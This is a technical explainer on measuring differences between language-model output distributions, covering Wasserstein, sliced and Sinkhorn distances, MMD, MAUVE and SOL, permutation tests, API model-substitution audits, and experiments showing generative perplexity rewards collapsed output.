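Text does not fill its embedding space. If it did, halving the error with 1,024-coordinate vectors would take about 2¹⁰²⁴ times as many samples. The sample size depends instead on the outputs' intrinsic dimension, which we can find by counting how many small balls it takes to cover nearly all the outputs. If halving the balls' diameter doubles the count, the outputs lie along something like a curve and have dimension 1, however many coordinates the vectors have. If halving the diameter multiplies the count by 2ˢ, the dimension is s. When s is more than 2p, the error in Wp from n samples shrinks roughly like n^(−1/s).

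The intrinsic dimension can also depend on scale. A model that tells ten stories with small variations produces ten tight clusters. At a coarse scale these look like ten points, and the differences within a cluster matter only once the sample is large. Weed and Bach show that if outputs lie in m balls of radius Δ, in a space of diameter 1, the expected W1 error for a sample of n outputs is at most 12√(m/n) as long as n is no more than m/(2Δ)². With ten clusters of radius 0.01, this fast rate holds for up to 25,000 outputs. But at 1,000 outputs the bound is 1.2, which is more than the largest possible W1 distance in this space. The theory explains why clustered text needs fewer samples than its number of coordinates suggests, but the floor still has to be measured.

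### Rare modes

A mode is a distinct kind of output, such as stories with a particular plot. If a mode has probability q, a sample of n independent outputs misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Probability of the mode | Answers sampled | Chance of missing it | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | about 300 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.7% | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 61% | about 30,000 |

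Sample size also limits what an evaluator can conclude about lost variety. If a reference has 100 equally likely modes, a sample of 100 answers misses about 37 of them. A second sample would miss about as many, but not all the same ones, and only about 40 modes would appear in both samples. An evaluator who counted missing modes without a baseline would wrongly conclude that a perfect model had lost more than a third of its variety.

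Even when a sample contains a rare mode, it may be too small for a transport distance to detect that mode. A mode that makes up 1% of outputs adds at most 1% of the largest possible distance to W1, or 0.1 on a harm scale from 0 to 10. If the scores are spread evenly, the average W1 between two samples from the same distribution stays above 0.1 until each sample has about 2,000 answers. In a ten-dimensional embedding, ignoring constants, it would take 10²⁰ answers to reduce the error to 1% of the largest possible distance. It is therefore better to count a failure directly if it can be named in advance, since the error in a count doesn't depend on the dimension of the embedding. For much rarer failures, evaluators can use importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and then corrects for the oversampling.

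### Slicing

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids the slow rates by never comparing the vectors in the full space:

1. Draw a random direction θ of length 1.
2. Project every model vector and every reference vector onto θ, which turns each into a single number.
3. Sort the two sets of numbers and compute the one-dimensional Wp between them.
4. Repeat for many directions, average the p-th powers of the distances, and take the p-th root.

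In symbols, with μ^θ for the projected distribution,

$$SW_p(\mu,\nu)=\left(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,W_p(\mu^\theta,\nu^\theta)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The sliced distance compares samples projected onto lines, so the rate at which its estimation error shrinks with sample size does not depend on the embedding's dimension. The sliced distance is never larger than the full one, and Wang shows that in finitely many dimensions one shrinks to zero exactly when the other does. Using a limited number of random directions adds a separate error. Using more directions reduces it, which requires more computation but no more answers from the model.

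However, the result no longer measures how far one set of texts must move to match the other. If every vector moves by 1 in the same direction, W2 is 1, but sliced W2 is 1/√d, because most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the move. With 1,024 coordinates, that is about 0.03. Projections also shrink the noise, so a test may still find the shift, but a small sliced distance does not guarantee that the full distance is small. The max-sliced distance finds such a shift more easily because it uses the direction with the largest difference instead of the average. But searching over directions reintroduces a dependence on dimension, and the general bound that Wang quotes grows in proportion to d. *SOL* (2026) adapts slicing to whole texts by slicing twice.

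### Smoothing the coupling

An optimal coupling fits the particular points in a sample very closely, including their accidents. Sinkhorn divergences make it less precise by adding a penalty:

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu)=\min_P\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,c(x_i,y_j)+\varepsilon\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\mu\otimes\nu).$$

Here c is the ground cost raised to the power p, and μ⊗ν is the coupling that pairs outputs at random. A larger ε keeps the solution closer to random pairing. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the solution by starting from a table that gives more weight to pairs with a lower c, then rescaling its rows and columns in turn until they add up to the required probabilities.

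The penalized cost has a flaw that matters for detecting collapse. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, show that it favors distributions that are narrower than the target. They therefore study a corrected version, which subtracts half of each distribution's cost to itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\mu,\nu)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\mu,\mu)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\nu,\nu).$$

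The survey example shows both the flaw and the limits of the correction. Human answers are spread evenly over 1 to 5, and one model always answers 3. When ε is very large, answers are paired at random, and the transport cost is the average over those pairs.

| Model and ground cost | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the human answers, distance | 1.6 | 0 |
| Always answers 3, distance | 1.2 | 0.4 |
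| Matches the human answers, squared distance | 4 | 0 |
| Always answers 3, squared distance | 2 | 0 |

Without the correction, the collapsed model scores better than a perfect one under both costs. The correction fixes this for plain distance. For squared distance, it leaves only the squared gap in means, which is zero here, so heavy smoothing hides the collapse entirely. Feydy and colleagues prove that with either cost and any finite ε, the corrected divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. But with squared distance and a large ε, the part that reflects lost variety may be too small to notice.

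Too little smoothing brings the sampling problem back. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn Divergences* (Genevay, Chizat and colleagues, 2018) proves that for smooth costs on a bounded space, the error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, but with a constant that grows rapidly as ε falls. For squared distance in a space of diameter 1, one factor in the constant is e^(5/ε), which is about 150 at ε = 1 and 5 × 10²¹ at ε = 0.1. The actual error seems to depend on ε much less strongly than this worst case. Genevay and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the same distribution 300 times per setting and plotted the average divergence, which measures the floor directly. With uniform samples and ε of 1 or more, the average fell at a similar rate in every dimension they tried. With smaller ε, it fell more slowly in higher dimensions.

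The penalized cost can also exceed the exact one by an amount that grows with both ε and the dimension, so no single value of ε suits every task. A report should give ε next to the typical ground cost, because 0.1 is light smoothing on a scale from 0 to 10 but may be heavy for embeddings that differ by 0.3. For n points, smoothing reduces the computation from on the order of n³ log n operations to about n².

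### Maximum mean discrepancy

With very heavy smoothing, a Sinkhorn divergence becomes a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In general, MMD starts from a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two outputs, and compares average similarities within and between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),$$

where X and X′ come from one distribution and Y and Y′ from the other. The sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. If the evaluator leaves out comparisons of an answer with itself, the estimate of MMD² averages exactly zero for identical distributions. It can be slightly negative in one sample and slightly positive in the next, so unlike W1 it has no floor, only noise.

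MMD, however, doesn't reliably reflect how far apart outputs are. If a whole distribution shifts by τ, its Wasserstein distance from the original is τ. Feydy and colleagues point out that the change in MMD also depends on the distribution's shape. The Gaussian kernel, one of the most common, is practically zero once two outputs are about five kernel widths apart, so it can't distinguish a bad answer from one ten times farther away. *AgentProv* (2026), an audit method for AI agents, uses a kernel that is 1 for identical choices and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of squared differences between choice frequencies, which doesn't depend on how different the choices are from each other.

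### A permutation test

A permutation test checks whether an observed distance is larger than chance would produce. It works with W1, a sliced distance, a Sinkhorn divergence or MMD:

1. Compute the distance between the model's answers and the reference answers.
2. Put all the answers into one pool, shuffle it, and deal out two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the distance between these groups.
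4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. Count the shuffled distances that are at least as large as the observed one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the p-value.

If both sets come from the same distribution, the labels "model" and "reference" are arbitrary, so the observed distance is equally likely to take any rank among the distances computed after shuffling the labels. Finite sampling keeps the shuffled distances above zero too, so comparing the observed distance with them accounts for this effect.

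The ten harm scores in the two sets, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 0, 1, 2, 3, 9, can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, which is few enough to check them all. No split has a W1 below 1.2, and the average is 1.78. In 116 of the splits, W1 is at least 2, the observed value, so the p-value is 116/252, or 0.46. The large difference in spread between the two versions could easily be due to chance, and the team would need many more answers before acting on it.

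The test also detects the collapsed model that looked closer than the reference itself. After shuffling, about half of each group consists of copies of the central answer. Copies in one group match copies in the other at zero distance, so the shuffled W1 is about 0.71, well below the observed value of 1.

When the reference is a model, the evaluator can draw fresh pairs of samples from it, instead of using permutation, to measure how large the distance can be by chance. Gao and colleagues prefer this method when extra samples are available, because permutation can reduce power, the probability of detecting a real difference. When the reference is a fixed set of human answers, only permutation is possible.

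### A bootstrap interval

A p-value does not say how large a difference is. For that, evaluators often use a bootstrap interval:

1. Draw a new set of model answers from the existing ones, with replacement and of the same size, so that some answers appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the reference answers.
3. Compute the distance between the two new sets.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

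For a transport distance, this interval tends to be too high, because resampling adds noise to data that already contain noise. It will also almost never include zero, because distances are never negative, so it can't show whether two distributions differ. The permutation test should be used for that, and the measured floor should be reported next to the interval. Neither resampling nor the permutation test can account for a rare mode that is missing from the sample.

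### Many prompts with few answers each

Evaluations often cover hundreds of prompts with perhaps ten answers to each. Pooling answers across prompts can hide differences, so the distance has to compare answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues do this by setting the kernel to zero for answers to different prompts, which makes their MMD an average over prompts. A permutation test should likewise shuffle answers only within each prompt. A bootstrap should first resample the prompts and then the answers within each chosen prompt, because ten answers to one prompt are less informative than one answer to each of ten prompts. If the evaluator cares only about those prompts, resampling the answers is enough.

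Adding prompts reduces random noise but does not lower the floor. With ten answers per prompt and harm scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, each prompt's W1 has a floor of about 1.4, and the average has the same floor whether it covers 25 prompts or 2,500. An evaluator can measure each prompt's floor and subtract it, or use MMD, whose errors cancel across prompts.

Another design needs only one answer per prompt from the model under test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare that answer with many answers from a trusted local copy. They score every answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then record the tested answer's percentile among the local ones. If the models are the same, the percentiles over all prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

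This takes only one query per prompt, but it can't detect every collapse. If a service draws one ordinary answer to each prompt and then repeats it forever, a single query returns an ordinary draw, and the percentiles are spread evenly even though the service's answers to a given prompt never vary. To detect lost variety within a prompt, an evaluator needs at least two answers to it.

### Checking which model a service runs

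The best-known application of these tests to language models is a 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues. A company that hosts someone else's model can save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, and customers see only the text. The test used MMD with a kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. In simulations with 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

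For the audit of commercial services, they therefore treated both precisions as legitimate and flagged a service only if it differed from each of them. They also used the MMD to measure how large the differences were. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 from Meta's weights, as far as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a programming task, some of the pairs they compared had a large MMD even though their accuracy was similar, below 10%. In one such pair, Perplexity's version of Llama-3.1 8B wrote incorrect code, while a copy of the model with 4-bit weights wrote nonsense.

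Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found lower power when they applied the same test to models with 8-bit weights in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to its 5% false-alarm rate. The test did better on larger models, but it fell to about chance when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. Gao and colleagues' median also covered watermarks and 4-bit weights, which probably explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues report that their percentile test had higher power than MMD in every setting they tried, with the same number of queries.

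Partial substitution would also be harder to detect than full substitution with transport distances. If a fraction q of answers comes from another model, W1 from the original is exactly q times what it would be under full substitution. If q is one-fifth and the measure's noise shrinks like 1/√n, detection takes about 25 times as many samples.

False alarms are harder to deal with because more samples make them worse. Cai and colleagues warn that the MMD between two unaltered copies of one model can be large because they run on different software. When they set two models to always choose the most likely token, the text from commercial services did not exactly match their own copy's on any of 100 prompts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to rounding. Computers add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and the workload, and the tiny discrepancies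 that result can change a token. The paper cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times in this supposedly deterministic mode, produced 80 different outputs. Two honest services may therefore have slightly different output distributions, and a test of exact equality will reject both given enough samples.

An embedding-based W1 might raise fewer of these alarms, since one extra word early in an answer shifts every later token but barely changes the embedding. The same tolerance could make it miss quantization. Auditors who can obtain token probabilities can use a more sensitive test. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detects a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier audits. But the strongest commercial models no longer provide those probabilities.

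It is more useful to test whether two distributions differ by more than harmless variation does than to test whether they are equal. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold using a pool of deployments that they consider acceptable, such as different types of chip. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) applies the idea to rewordings of a prompt that don't change its meaning. For a yes/no answer, it estimates the probability of "yes" under several harmless rewordings, and reports a difference only if the new probability is farther than a set tolerance from all of them. The difference between two such probabilities is the W1 distance for a yes/no outcome, so the rule extends directly to scales with more than two points. W1 has an advantage over MMD here because the people choosing the tolerance can interpret a value such as 0.2 points on a harm scale.

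Before relying on any such test, an evaluator should check its power at the planned sample size. One way is to replace a known share of the reference answers, say 5%, with the kind of failure that matters, such as harmful answers, then run the whole procedure a few hundred times and count how often it detects the change.

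## Comparing whole texts: experiments with planted collapse

Several groups have planted failures in collections of whole texts to find out which measures detect them. The usual failure is a collapse, in which copies of one text replace varied ones. Most of this work comes from researchers studying diffusion language models, which start from noise or blanks and refine a whole text over many steps. Computing the exact probability that such a model gives to a text is usually impractical, so its developers have to judge it by its samples, as outsiders do with a closed commercial model.

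### What one vector per text leaves out

The encoder, the network that turns texts into vectors, is usually a separate, fixed language model. It computes a vector, called the hidden state, at every token position. In a causal encoder such as GPT-2, each hidden state depends only on the token at its position and the ones before it. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 hidden states, and most measures reduce them to a single vector.

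One way to compare whole texts is to keep only the last hidden state of each, which depends on the entire text. In *SOL*, which proposes a transport distance for text, Kornhardt and colleagues cite a proof that different texts almost never share a last state. The last state therefore preserves everything in principle, but in practice it mostly reflects the last few words. When the researchers replaced ten tokens at the start of texts of up to 256 tokens, a sliced distance between last states rose from 0.97 to 2.55, whereas replacing ten at the end raised it to 23.92.

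Another way is mean pooling, which averages all the hidden states. It gives every position the same weight but loses the spread of the states. Suppose text A has two hidden states with values −1 and 1 along some direction, and text B has two with values −3 and 3. Both average 0, so the two texts look identical along that direction.

The third option is to keep every hidden state, as a cloud of points. The cloud has no order, but word order still affects it because each state depends on the words around it. To compare the cloud with averages, Kornhardt and colleagues made ten kinds of change to real texts and measured each with a distance between clouds and a distance between averages. Relative to the same distances for unaltered texts, shuffling selected words multiplied the cloud distance by 15.8 and the average-based distance by 10.7, while reordering sentences multiplied them by 2.6 and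 2.1. The cloud distance responded more strongly in nine of the ten tests, although the average-based distance also responded in all ten.

### Fréchet distances and MAUVE

*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) adapted a standard measure from image generation to text. It fits a normal distribution to the vectors of each collection and computes the W2 distance between the two fits. With m for the mean vectors and C for the covariance matrices, which describe how the vectors spread around their mean, the square of this Fréchet distance is

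$$\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

On a single scale, a Fréchet distance consists of the mean and spread parts of squared W2, without the shape part. It therefore cannot distinguish a skewed distribution from a symmetric one with the same mean and standard deviation. It does detect a complete collapse, because copies of one text have no spread. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used a version of it to choose between models, but found that it can be sensitive to sentence length.

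Covariances are also hard to estimate in many dimensions. Hidden states in GPT-2 Large have 1,280 coordinates, so their covariance matrix has about 820,000 distinct entries. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) computed Fréchet distances from 1,024 texts per model. Six of their twelve trained models scored between 368.8 and 372.2, and much of each score may be sampling noise that all six share. The paper lists a score of 0 for real text, but this apparently comes from comparing the reference texts with themselves, so it doesn't show how much sampling noise the other scores contain.

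The best-known measure made for text is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021). It works as follows:

1. Turn every model text and every human text into one vector, traditionally the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large.
2. Group all the vectors into K clusters of nearby points.
3. Compute the share of human texts, p, and the share of model texts, q, in each cluster.
4. Mix the two sets of shares, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, and compute exp(−c·KL(q‖r)) and exp(−c·KL(p‖r)), where c is a constant such as 5.
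5. Repeat for many values of λ between 0 and 1. The pairs of numbers trace a curve, the divergence frontier, and MAUVE is the area under it.

The first number in each pair is low if the model often produces texts that people rarely write, and the second is low if the model misses texts that people do write. Comparing each distribution with a mixture keeps the KL divergences finite. If the shares match, both numbers and the area are 1. If human texts are evenly divided between two clusters and all the model's texts are in one of them, an equal mixture with c = 5 gives 0.24 and 0.49.

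Clustering discards most of the information about distance. KL divergence treats all clusters as equally different, so a model that puts too many texts into a neighboring cluster gets the same score as one that puts them into a remote cluster. MAUVE scores also depend on how many clusters and texts are used. Franca and Tong found that every model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024, and one model fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew.

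When MAUVE is computed from last hidden states, it is sensitive to how texts end. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the MAUVE scores of two sizes of one diffusion model differed by 0.168. Removing the last eight tokens from every text reduced the difference to 0.024.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses MAUVE with a newer encoder, comparing Gemini embeddings of human messages and language models' continuations. Base models score between 0.95 and 0.97. For comparison, two sets of real web pages scored 0.97 in one of Kornhardt and colleagues' tests, though with a different encoder.

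### Why generative perplexity rewards collapse

Papers on diffusion language models most often report generative perplexity. A fixed scoring model, usually GPT-2 Large, computes the probability of each token in the generated texts, given the tokens before it. Generative perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a low value means that the scoring model assigns high probability to the tokens on average.

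Franca and Tong explain why this rewards collapse. Let G be the output distribution of the model under test and R the distribution of the scoring model. For whole texts, the average negative log probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[-\log R(x)\right]=H(G)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R).$$

The entropy H(G) measures how varied the model's texts are. A model can therefore improve its score by moving closer to the scoring model or by losing variety. A model gets the best possible score by always writing the single text to which R gives the highest probability. The measure also favors texts that resemble the scoring model's own. In a comparison by Kornhardt and colleagues, GPT-2 Large assigned a perplexity of 7.5 to its own texts and 8.5 to texts by the more capable GPT-2 XL.

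Researchers usually also report token entropy to detect collapse. It measures the variety of tokens within each text, averaged over texts. It is low if a model repeats one word, but it cannot detect a model that produces the same varied text every time.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, prove that for texts of equal length, a model with at most three different outputs can match any model's average log perplexity and average token entropy. Each text can be plotted as a point using its log perplexity and token entropy. The point for a model's two averages always lies inside a triangle whose corners are three of its texts, or on a line between two of them. A model that produced only those texts, in the right proportions, would have the same two averages. Taking more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the averages more precise.

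### SOL, step by step

SOL, short for sliced optimal transport for language, compares two collections of token clouds. Comparing the clouds directly would require solving a transport problem for every pair of texts, or 25 million problems for two collections of 5,000, and then another one to match the collections. SOL replaces all of this with projections and sorting:

1. Run every text through the encoder and keep all its hidden states as a cloud.
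2. Draw a random direction and project every hidden state onto it. Each text is now a list of numbers. Sorting the list gives the text's quantile function Q(u), the value that a fraction u of its projected states do not exceed.
3. Draw a random smooth curve g(u) and compute $z=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,g(u)\,du$. Each text is now a single number.
4. Sort the numbers for the model texts and for the reference texts, pair them by rank, and average the squared differences. This is the squared W2 distance in one dimension.
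5. Repeat for every combination of 1,024 directions and 1,024 curves. Average the results, multiply by the number of coordinates in a hidden state, and take the square root.

The second projection keeps information that mean pooling loses. Suppose text A has projected states −1 and 1, and text B has −3 and 3. Both average 0, so z is 0 for both texts if g is 1 everywhere. If g is −1 on the lower half and 1 on the upper half, z is 1 for A and 3 for B. With only constant curves, SOL would be a sliced distance between the averages.

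SOL is a true metric if the encoder never gives two different texts the same last hidden state and the random curves can come arbitrarily close to any curve. *SOL* proves that, under these conditions, the distance between two finite collections is zero only when they contain the same texts in the same proportions. The proof relies on a causal encoder, where each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to that point. It does not directly cover Dream-7B, the encoder the paper recommends, whose hidden states depend on the whole text. The result also applies only to exact SOL, while computed values use a limited number of directions and curves.

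The computation takes little time compared with producing the texts. For 5,000 texts, computing the hidden states with GPT-2 Large took 71 seconds on one graphics card, and the rest took about one second.

### Replacing a collection with copies of one text

Kornhardt and colleagues planted a collapse using two disjoint sets of 3,000 sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each sequence was 1,024 tokens long. They kept one set as the reference and replaced more and more of the other with copies of a single sequence. SOL rose sharply, while generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9 and token entropy stayed at about 5.44, even when all the sequences in that set were identical.

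Perplexity improved because GPT-2 Large predicts the copied sequence well. All the sequences have the same length, so the logarithm of perplexity changes linearly with the share of copies, from its value for the varied set to its value for the copied sequence. If half the sequences were copies, perplexity would be about 11.2. Copying a sequence that GPT-2 Large predicts poorly would have made perplexity worse, because repetition itself has no effect on it.

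Jiang and colleagues chose a passage that improves both conventional scores. They also planted failures other than exact copying, each in a collection of 512 texts:

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One passage copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Each text repeats its own first half | 4.63 | 5.264 |
| Fragments of unrelated, predictable texts joined together | 11.51 | 5.596 |
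| 205 repetitive texts and 307 joined from random fragments | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The last collection has almost the same token entropy as real text, because one defect lowers it and the other raises it. In another test, the researchers made 512 versions of one article by changing its names and numbers. The versions had the same tokens at 986 of 1,024 positions, but no two were identical, so a search for exact duplicates would find nothing.

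Jiang and colleagues found that MAUVE also detects the collapse when copies of a single passage replace a collection. SOL is therefore better than perplexity with token entropy at detecting complete collapse, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer SOL to MAUVE.

### Missing topics and sampling temperature

A more moderate test used AG News, a collection of news articles labeled by topic. Kornhardt and colleagues used a reference with equal numbers of world and sports articles. Starting from different articles in the same proportions, they gradually removed sports in one series and added business and science in another. SOL rose at every step in both series, so a rise in SOL cannot show whether topics are being lost or added.

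The smallest step in the first series lowered the share of sports articles from 50% to 49.5%. SOL could detect such a small change partly because the researchers fixed each topic's share. If a model chose topics at random, the share of sports in 5,000 articles would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points, so a real drop of half a point could easily go unnoticed. A distance between mean-pooled vectors also ranked nearly all the steps correctly, so this test does not show much benefit from token clouds.

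Sampling temperature changes variety in a way that also happens in normal use. The researchers generated texts with GPT-2 Large at five temperatures and compared them with human web text, using several encoders. Lower values are better, but only within a column, because each encoder has its own scale:

| Temperature | GPT-2 Large | Qwen3-0.6B | OLMo-2-1B | Dream-7B | OLMo-2-1B, text entered twice |
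|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.87 | 6.78 | 8.56 | 27.23 | 9.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 5.18 | 4.10 | 21.50 | 6.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.01 | 5.26 | 4.76 | 21.09 | 5.42 |
| 1.1 | 1.07 | 5.57 | 6.05 | 21.98 | 4.92 |
| 1.3 | 1.43 | 6.54 | 8.56 | 25.79 | 4.88 |

With ordinary encoding, the best temperature is 0.9 or 1.0, as one would expect for a model trained to imitate such text. The last column shows results for a method that makes a causal encoder less sensitive to position. The encoder processes two copies of the text in a row, and SOL uses only the hidden states from the second. The best value then becomes 1.3, so an evaluator using this method would choose a different temperature for the same model.

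The same experiment on a diffusion model, MDLM, shows that perplexity can be misleading. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 improved generative perplexity from 59.2 to 7.3, while SOL with GPT-2 Large nearly doubled, from 2.17 to 4.19. In this case token entropy also indicated the problem, falling from 5.44 to 3.88.

### Gibberish with good scores

Franca and Tong wrote four simple programs that generate text without any training. *Periodic* cycles through the most common tokens in a collection, always in the same order. *Mirror* fills half a text with random common tokens and then copies that half. *Phrase bank* joins common five-token phrases at random, and the fourth program picks common tokens independently. The table compares three of these programs with real text and two trained diffusion models, Plaid and CoBit-M:

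| Source | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | MAUVE | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 | 397 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 | 716 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 | 2,228 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 | 708 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 | 624 |

Periodic had a lower perplexity than eleven of the twelve trained models, although it produces the same meaningless list every time. With other settings, its perplexity was between 4.7 and 7.1, far lower than real text's, and its token entropy was within the range of the trained models. MAUVE was close to zero for all four programs. The Fréchet distance was clearly poor for Periodic, but slightly better for Mirror and Phrase bank than for CoBit-M.

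CoBit-M, a trained model, had this problem without anyone planting it. Its texts overlapped heavily in wording, with an average similarity of 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real texts. As the developers' sampling procedure ran for more steps, perplexity improved, but the texts became more alike and moved further from real text on a separate distance measure.

### What human and model judges found

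Franca and Tong also had four language models choose the better of two full texts in thousands of comparisons. Three ranked all four simple programs below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, marked 93% of its comparisons as ties, usually because it rated both texts as bad.

A judge that sees two texts at a time can reject gibberish but cannot detect that a model keeps writing the same thing. Nemotron, the judge that gave the fewest ties, ranked CoBit-M third among the trained models despite its lack of variety. Any score for individual texts has the same limitation, because the average can never exceed the score of the best text, and a model that only repeats that text reaches the maximum.

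Nine people made 300 similar comparisons, but they saw only the first 35 words of each text and no texts from the simple programs. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with Nemotron's. The people rated two diffusion models above real text, which Nemotron ranked first by a wide margin. With only 41 to 49 comparisons per model, the order of the top three could be due to chance, and 35 words may be too few to reveal incoherence.

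Kornhardt and colleagues tested whether SOL agrees with people better than MAUVE does. They reused human judgments from the original MAUVE study, which compared texts from eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method. Since the original texts were incomplete, they generated new ones with the same eight combinations. The table gives rank correlations with the human judgments, taking the lowest value after allowing for variation between runs:

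| Encoder and text length | Measure | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 1,024 tokens | MAUVE | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| | SOL | 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 Large, 256 tokens | MAUVE | 0.881 | 0.643 | 0.833 |
| | SOL | 0.952 | 0.762 | 0.929 |
| Dream-7B, 256 tokens | MAUVE | 0.905 | 0.690 | 0.881 |
| | SOL | 0.976 | 0.857 | 0.976 |

SOL does better in every row pair, but two of the three differences at 1,024 tokens are only 0.024, which is how much the correlation changes when two neighbors swap places in a ranking of eight items. The differences at 256 tokens are larger, and that comparison is fairer because the human judges saw at most 256 tokens. At this length, however, with the OLMo encoder, MAUVE agreed slightly better than SOL with judgments of how interesting the texts were. The judges rated individual texts, so these correlations measure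 how well SOL tracks quality, not how well it detects lost variety.

### Real-text floors and the choice of encoder

With two sets of 5,000 real OpenWebText sequences, Kornhardt and colleagues measured a floor for SOL of 2.07 using Dream-7B and 0.20 using GPT-2 Large. Here are those floors next to the scores of some of the models they tested:

| Source | Generative perplexity | SOL, GPT-2 Large | SOL, Dream-7B |
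|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 14.9 | 0.20 | 2.07 |
| Soft-Masked (diffusion) | 16.7 | 0.61 | 18.97 |
| Autoregressive baseline | 34.9 | 1.06 | 22.21 |
| LDDM-U (diffusion) | 28.2 | 1.01 | 24.21 |
| LangFlow (diffusion) | 36.9 | 1.37 | 30.54 |
| vMF (diffusion) | 56.3 | 1.55 | 30.58 |

With Dream-7B as the encoder, even the best model scores about nine times the floor, so sampling noise explains very little of its distance from real text. With GPT-2 Large, the same model scores only three times the floor. The encoder can also change the ranking. With GPT-2 Large, LDDM-U is slightly closer to real text than the autoregressive baseline, which writes token by token as most language models do, but with Dream-7B, LDDM-U is farther away. LangFlow and vMF have nearly the same SOL with Dream-7B, although their perplexities are very different.

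The position of a change within a text explains part of the disagreement between encoders. Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled a fifth of the tokens in the first or last 5% of each text. With GPT-2 Large, SOL rose from 0.224 to 0.340 when the change was at the start, but only to 0.226 when it was at the end. In a causal encoder, an early change affects every later hidden state, while a late change affects only a few. SOL with GPT-2 Large therefore has the opposite weakness to MAUVE with last hidden states, and it could miss a model whose answers go wrong only in the final sentence. With Dream-7B, SOL was about equally sensitive to both changes.

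Shuffling 1% of the words raised squared SOL by 46% with GPT-2 Large but by only 2% to 6% with three encoders made for comparing meaning. This weak response is another drawback of such encoders for someone checking for damaged text, but someone comparing the opinions in a set of answers might prefer an encoder that ignores small differences in wording.

Franca and Tong compared the effects of encoder and distance by combining five encoders with MAUVE, a Fréchet distance, MMD and energy distance, which is based on average distances between points. With a fixed encoder, the four measures ranked 16 text sources almost identically, with correlations from 0.92 to 0.997. The sources included the four simple programs, which are easy to rank last and so probably inflated the agreement. Changing the encoder moved one trained model from second place to ninth. An evaluator should therefore repeat a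 comparison with a different encoder before trying another distance.

### From planted collapse to a model's answers

A deployed model is more likely to give nearly the same answer each time someone repeats a prompt, while still varying its answers across prompts, than to give the same text for every prompt. Most of the planted tests cannot represent the first pattern because they use unconditional generation, where the model writes text without a prompt.

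Kornhardt and colleagues ran one test with prompts, in which GPT-2 XL continued the openings of 5,000 web documents. SOL was 0.27 with top-p sampling, 0.51 with plain sampling and 3.78 when the model always chose the most likely token. But the model wrote only one continuation per opening, so the test could not have detected a model that always gives the same good continuation for a given opening.

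The models are also small and old by current standards. The human comparison used GPT-2 models from 2019, and Plaid, which did well in both the human and the model judgments, has 1.3 billion parameters. SOL needs only a model's texts, so researchers could apply it to the strongest commercial models. But those models write far better than the ones in these tests, and their failures may be subtler than shuffled words or repeated passages.

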